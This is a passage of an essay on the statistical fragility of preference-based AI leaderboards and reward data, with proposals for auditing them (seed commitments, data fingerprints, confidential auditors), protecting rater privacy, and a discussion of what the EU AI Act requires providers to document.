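| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both versions of GPT-4, and the two critical votes were losses by one of them to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such losses matter so much because, under Bradley–Terry, a loss pulls a model's score down in proportion to how likely the model was to win. A model that leads its opponent by 3 points has a 95% chance of winning, compared with 50% against an equal opponent, so the unexpected loss pulls its score down almost twice as hard.

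These figures describe the worst case, in which the removed votes are the ones with the most effect. Removing two random votes would hardly ever matter. The result doesn't show that the whole ranking is unreliable, since the two leaders were almost level. MT-bench was more stable, perhaps because it used expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. Votes by AI judges were not consistently more or less stable than human votes.

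Developers filter out spam, duplicates and careless raters, and two teams with slightly different filters could easily disagree about two votes. The record should therefore include the discarded ballots and the reason for discarding each one. It should also include when the developer chose the filter, because someone who knows which votes matter can write a reasonable-sounding rule that removes them.

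### What the margin of error covers

The formula for sample sizes covers only error from the chance selection of raters, not error from the training seed or the test itself. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers repeated their fine-tuning and changed only the seed, which set some initial weights and the order of the data. The spread between runs was roughly twice as large as the usual sampling error. They concluded that some differences they had previously reported were too small for their method to detect.

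The opposite mistake is to attribute noise in the test to the seed. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorts training problems by difficulty, based on a model's sampled answers. With 32 samples, the problems picked out by models trained with different seeds overlapped by 75.1%, measured as the share of problems in either set that appear in both. Testing one fixed model twice gave an overlap of only 79.8%, so new samples from the same model reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds.

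To be useful, a margin of error needs a list of what varied, which could be the raters, the seed, the test samples, or all of them. If a developer reports that red leads blue by 0.31 ± 0.05 but varied only the raters, another team using a different seed may well get a lead outside that range.

### Letting an outsider check

An outsider with the ballots, code and seed can rerun the fit, but this doesn't show that the developer chose the seed fairly. In the experiment with five seeds, the standard deviation on "Ties" was 0.072. If scores follow a bell curve, a developer who tries 20 seeds and publishes the best one can expect a score about 0.13 above the average, and a rerun would reproduce that score. To prevent this, the developer can commit to a seed before training, or use one from a public lottery held after the ballots are in.

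The same approach works for the ballots and the rule. Before fitting anything, the developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the data and code, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor can later check that the files still match it. To check that the ballots were genuine, which a fingerprint can't prove, the auditor could ask a random sample of raters to confirm their answers. This again requires a record of the raters' identities.

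Reruns can take a lot of computation. Banerjee and colleagues needed 51 hours on four graphics processors to train their small initial reward model. An auditor of a much larger system might have to check the tally and a few training stages instead of repeating everything.

### Releasing ballots without exposing raters

The main objection to publishing individual ballots is privacy. Replacing names with numbers doesn't make raters anonymous if their answers identify them. There are 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, ways to answer 33 two-way comparisons, which is more than the number of people alive. Someone who already knows a few of a rater's answers might therefore find the rest. Publishing conversations is riskier, because PRISM asked some participants to discuss their values, including religion, family and politics, and links what they wrote to demographic profiles.

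Informed consent lets raters accept the risk of being identified, but it can't undo a later identification or recall copies of a public file. The consent form in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) told participants that researchers would store their data under a numeric identity and release it publicly. Participants could decline to answer demographic questions and could withdraw their data within 14 days.

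Another option is to publish only the total number of wins for each response in each pair. These totals are enough to refit a Bradley–Terry model in which each response has its own score, and to compute the Borda count or ranked pairs. They aren't enough for instant runoff, which depends on how many raters rank each alternative first, or for a neural reward model, which requires the text of the prompts and responses. They also aren't enough to calculate a margin of error that allows for correlated answers.

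A developer can also publish the totals and a fingerprint, and give the full ballots to an independent auditor who must keep them confidential. This protects raters better than open release and still permits a full check, but everyone else has to trust the auditor. That seems reasonable for sensitive conversations, though open release would do little harm if raters were only ranking three colours.

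Open datasets show that detailed records are feasible. PRISM contains 68,371 ratings from participants in 75 countries. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons from five countries, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so researchers can measure disagreement directly. Detailed records also expose a dataset's limits. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's participants are disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking, and *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer multi-country dataset, criticises PRISM for its Western focus.

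### What developers disclose and what the law requires

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites a 2025 analysis by Chalkidis, which found that commercial developers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. Without this information, an outside team can't repeat the collection of preferences, even if the developer releases the finished model.

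The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires most providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Providers must also describe where their training data came from, how they selected and filtered it, and how many data points it contains. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in 2025, includes a form for this documentation.

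Annex XI doesn't mention raters, comparison frequencies or aggregation rules. An authority could argue that the aggregation rule is a key design choice, since it helps determine what the model is trained to optimise. But a provider could write "human preferences" and leave out how it combined them. The documentation goes to authorities, not the public, so even complete documentation would not let independent researchers rerun the aggregation.
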